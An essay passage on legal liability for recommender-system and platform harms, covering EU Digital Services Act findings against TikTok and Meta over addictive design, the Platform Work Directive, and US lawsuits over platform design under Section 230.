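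Companies can also be liable for failures that involve many employees. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked, and managers had dismissed requests for a warning light on the bridge. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But the manslaughter case against it collapsed because the law required a guilty individual senior enough to stand for the company. Parliament changed this rule in 2007, and courts can now convict a company for how its senior managers organised its work.

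A platform's operator isn't automatically responsible for what its viewers do, because they aren't its employees, but it can be responsible for how it arranged their interactions.

### Does calling it an agent excuse the company?

If YouTube's recommender and its users form an autonomous agent that nobody controls, Google could blame the agent for any harm it causes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

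The argument deserved to lose, because the keeper of an agent can still be responsible for what it does. The owner of a tiger can't excuse a bite by saying the tiger chose to bite. The law makes owners of dangerous animals liable, even if they were careful, partly because such animals act for themselves. Cristianini and colleagues allow for this answer when they ask whether it is reasonable to let an autonomous agent operate in this way at all. An operator that couldn't control its platform would have a reason to shut it down.

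They also think that describing these systems by their goals might help to regulate them. A regulator that accepts this would focus less on what the designers hoped for and more on what the software's training rewards and what users do as a result. It would then have the operator change the reward and check whether the outcome changes. This gives the operator fairly clear duties, which blaming the algorithm does not.

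But most of this requires only that the recommender software has a goal. Counting millions of viewers as part of the agent adds little for the regulator, and it makes the operator look like one contributor among many. Cristianini and colleagues suggest that the system's goals may drift as new participants join, which also lets a company blame the newcomers. The objection is fair against loose talk about systems that nobody controls, but it is weaker against their definition of autonomy, which leaves room for an operator's control.

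### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its duties on the company that provides a service, so regulators don't have to decide whether a platform is an agent. The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact, the companies running them must assess "systemic risks" from the design or functioning of their service, or from how people use it. They therefore have to examine what their software and users do together.

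The company must consider how its recommender contributes to risks, including those to physical and mental well-being. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, which can include changing the recommender.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, went further in a statement that Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. She said the Act makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users". The duties to assess and reduce risks are narrower. A company can breach them by ignoring a risk, even if nobody can prove that the company made a particular user ill. If it takes effective measures, it may comply with them even though some users still come to harm.

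The Commission first applied these duties to addictive design in February 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and that TikTok's tools for limiting screen time were too easy to dismiss. In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Meta's platforms in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

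A third finding, in November, was about the "rabbit holes" that TikTok's recommender can lead people into when they watch videos about sadness or body image. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks the software gives more weight to viewing time than to users' requests to see less of something.

For example, software that ranks videos might add 1 point for each minute that someone will probably watch and subtract 1 if they have pressed "not interested" on similar videos. A girl has pressed the button on dieting videos but tends to watch them for 3 minutes, so the next one scores 3 − 1 = 2 points. It ranks above a cat video, which scores 1 because she would watch it for 1 minute. If the software ignored viewing time, the dieting video would score −1 and the cat video 0, so the cat video would rank higher.

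The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want, and test the algorithm regularly. The testing may matter most, because software that can't use viewing time might learn to use likes or repeat visits instead, and these could lead the girl back to dieting videos.

All these remedies depend on the company's ability to change how its platform behaves. Any operator can switch off autoplay, but making a recommender less engagement-oriented requires steering it. The Commission hasn't said how anyone would measure whether Meta had done enough.

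TikTok rejects the findings, and all three were still preliminary in early December 2026. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

A court may reject the findings. Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that a penalty requires a rule clear enough for the company to have known what it had to do. The Act doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll, and the Commission hasn't used its power to publish guidelines on the subject. The company can therefore complain that it couldn't foresee what the law required. Vague rules can cover new features that a law naming autoplay would miss, but guidelines would preserve most of that flexibility. Morgan also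 notes that the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a final decision against X. At that pace, decisions on addictive design would come in July 2027 for TikTok and December 2027 for Meta, before any appeals.

Very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict, for example, a person's interests. A chronological feed qualifies, and a list of the most popular videos can too. This duty applies whether or not the company can control any collective outcome. Users can avoid personal recommendations, but those who keep the usual feed see much the same as before.

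### The Platform Work Directive

Cristianini and colleagues worry that software will make workers compete for the lowest pay, or nudge them into working longer than they want. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) regulates companies that manage people through software. It treats the company as the actor, even if a driver only ever deals with an app.

The EU directive on platform work presumes that a person is an employee when a company directs and controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports a European Commission estimate that companies wrongly classify about one in five platform workers as self-employed. Under the directive, an operator that tells investors its software manages drivers precisely will find it harder to argue in court that those drivers run their own businesses.

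Under the Platform Work Directive, software could still flag a ride-hailing driver whose rating fell below the platform's minimum, but a person would have to decide whether to suspend the account. The driver could ask for an explanation and a review. If the decision violated the driver's rights, the company would have to correct it within two weeks or, if that was impossible, pay compensation (Equinet, *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive*, 2024).

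Qualified staff must also monitor and regularly evaluate the automated systems, and the directive protects them from retaliation for doing so. The company must consult workers' representatives before it makes substantial changes. It may not monitor private conversations, track workers when they are off duty, or use workers' data to predict whether they will join a union. The ban on predicting union membership should make it harder to keep likely organisers apart.

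The directive realistically assumes that a company can control what happens to each account, but not that it can control collective results, such as what drivers across a city earn after their number doubles. Human review can also become a formality. Someone who has to check 300 suspensions in an eight-hour day has just over a minute and a half for each and will probably approve nearly all of them.

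Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), while Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employee status. In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. In most of the EU, the driver would therefore still have to rely on older and often weaker rules.

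The Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delays with a different directive. But adopting a law on time doesn't guarantee that it will be a good one. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the directive to weaken workers' protections in other sectors.

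### Lawsuits over design in the United States

In most of the American cases, the plaintiffs say a platform has already harmed them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects companies from claims based on what their users post. Plaintiffs therefore sue over features the companies designed, such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

In March 2026, in the first of these cases to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360 reported in *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July. In such a case, the law treats the companies as the actors, and the jury decides whether they took reasonable care, not whether they meant to cause harm.

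Courts have tried to separate design from content by asking what a company would have to change. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a car crash sued Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, saying the filter encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the case continue because Snap could have removed the filter without altering anything its users posted.

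A recommender is harder to classify, because its job is to choose posts. In 2023 the federal judge overseeing many of the youth cases considered the platforms' features separately. She allowed design claims over poor parental controls and missing tools for limiting one's own use, but held that Section 230 blocked design claims over endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use. The same year, a state judge in Los Angeles let negligence claims proceed but rejected product liability claims, because she didn't consider the platforms products.

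In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't protect. A ten-year-old girl had died after trying a "blackout challenge" that appeared in her feed. The judges stressed that she hadn't searched for it and suggested the result might have been different if she had. The court thus attributed the choice of what to recommend to the company, while Cristianini and colleagues attribute such choices to the software and its users together.

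Design and content can't be completely separated as causes of harm, since autoplay would keep few people awake if all the videos were dull. But the distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. Switching autoplay off at night doesn't require anyone to judge what is in the videos, while keeping dieting videos away from teenagers does.

Most of the changes so far have come from settlements. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $18 billion over ten years and agreed to limit how teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. About $5 billion of that money depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements, according to Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026). A small Kentucky school district was due to receive $27 million. The second Los Angeles trial ended in early November, before opening statements, when Snap became the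 last of the four companies to settle.

In late October, more than 3,300 lawsuits by young people and their families were pending in California's state courts, and over 1,000 school districts across the country had also sued. Settling spares executives from testifying (The Straits Times, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, 2026). It also means fewer cases reach the appeals courts, which have yet to agree on whether a recommendation counts as design or content.
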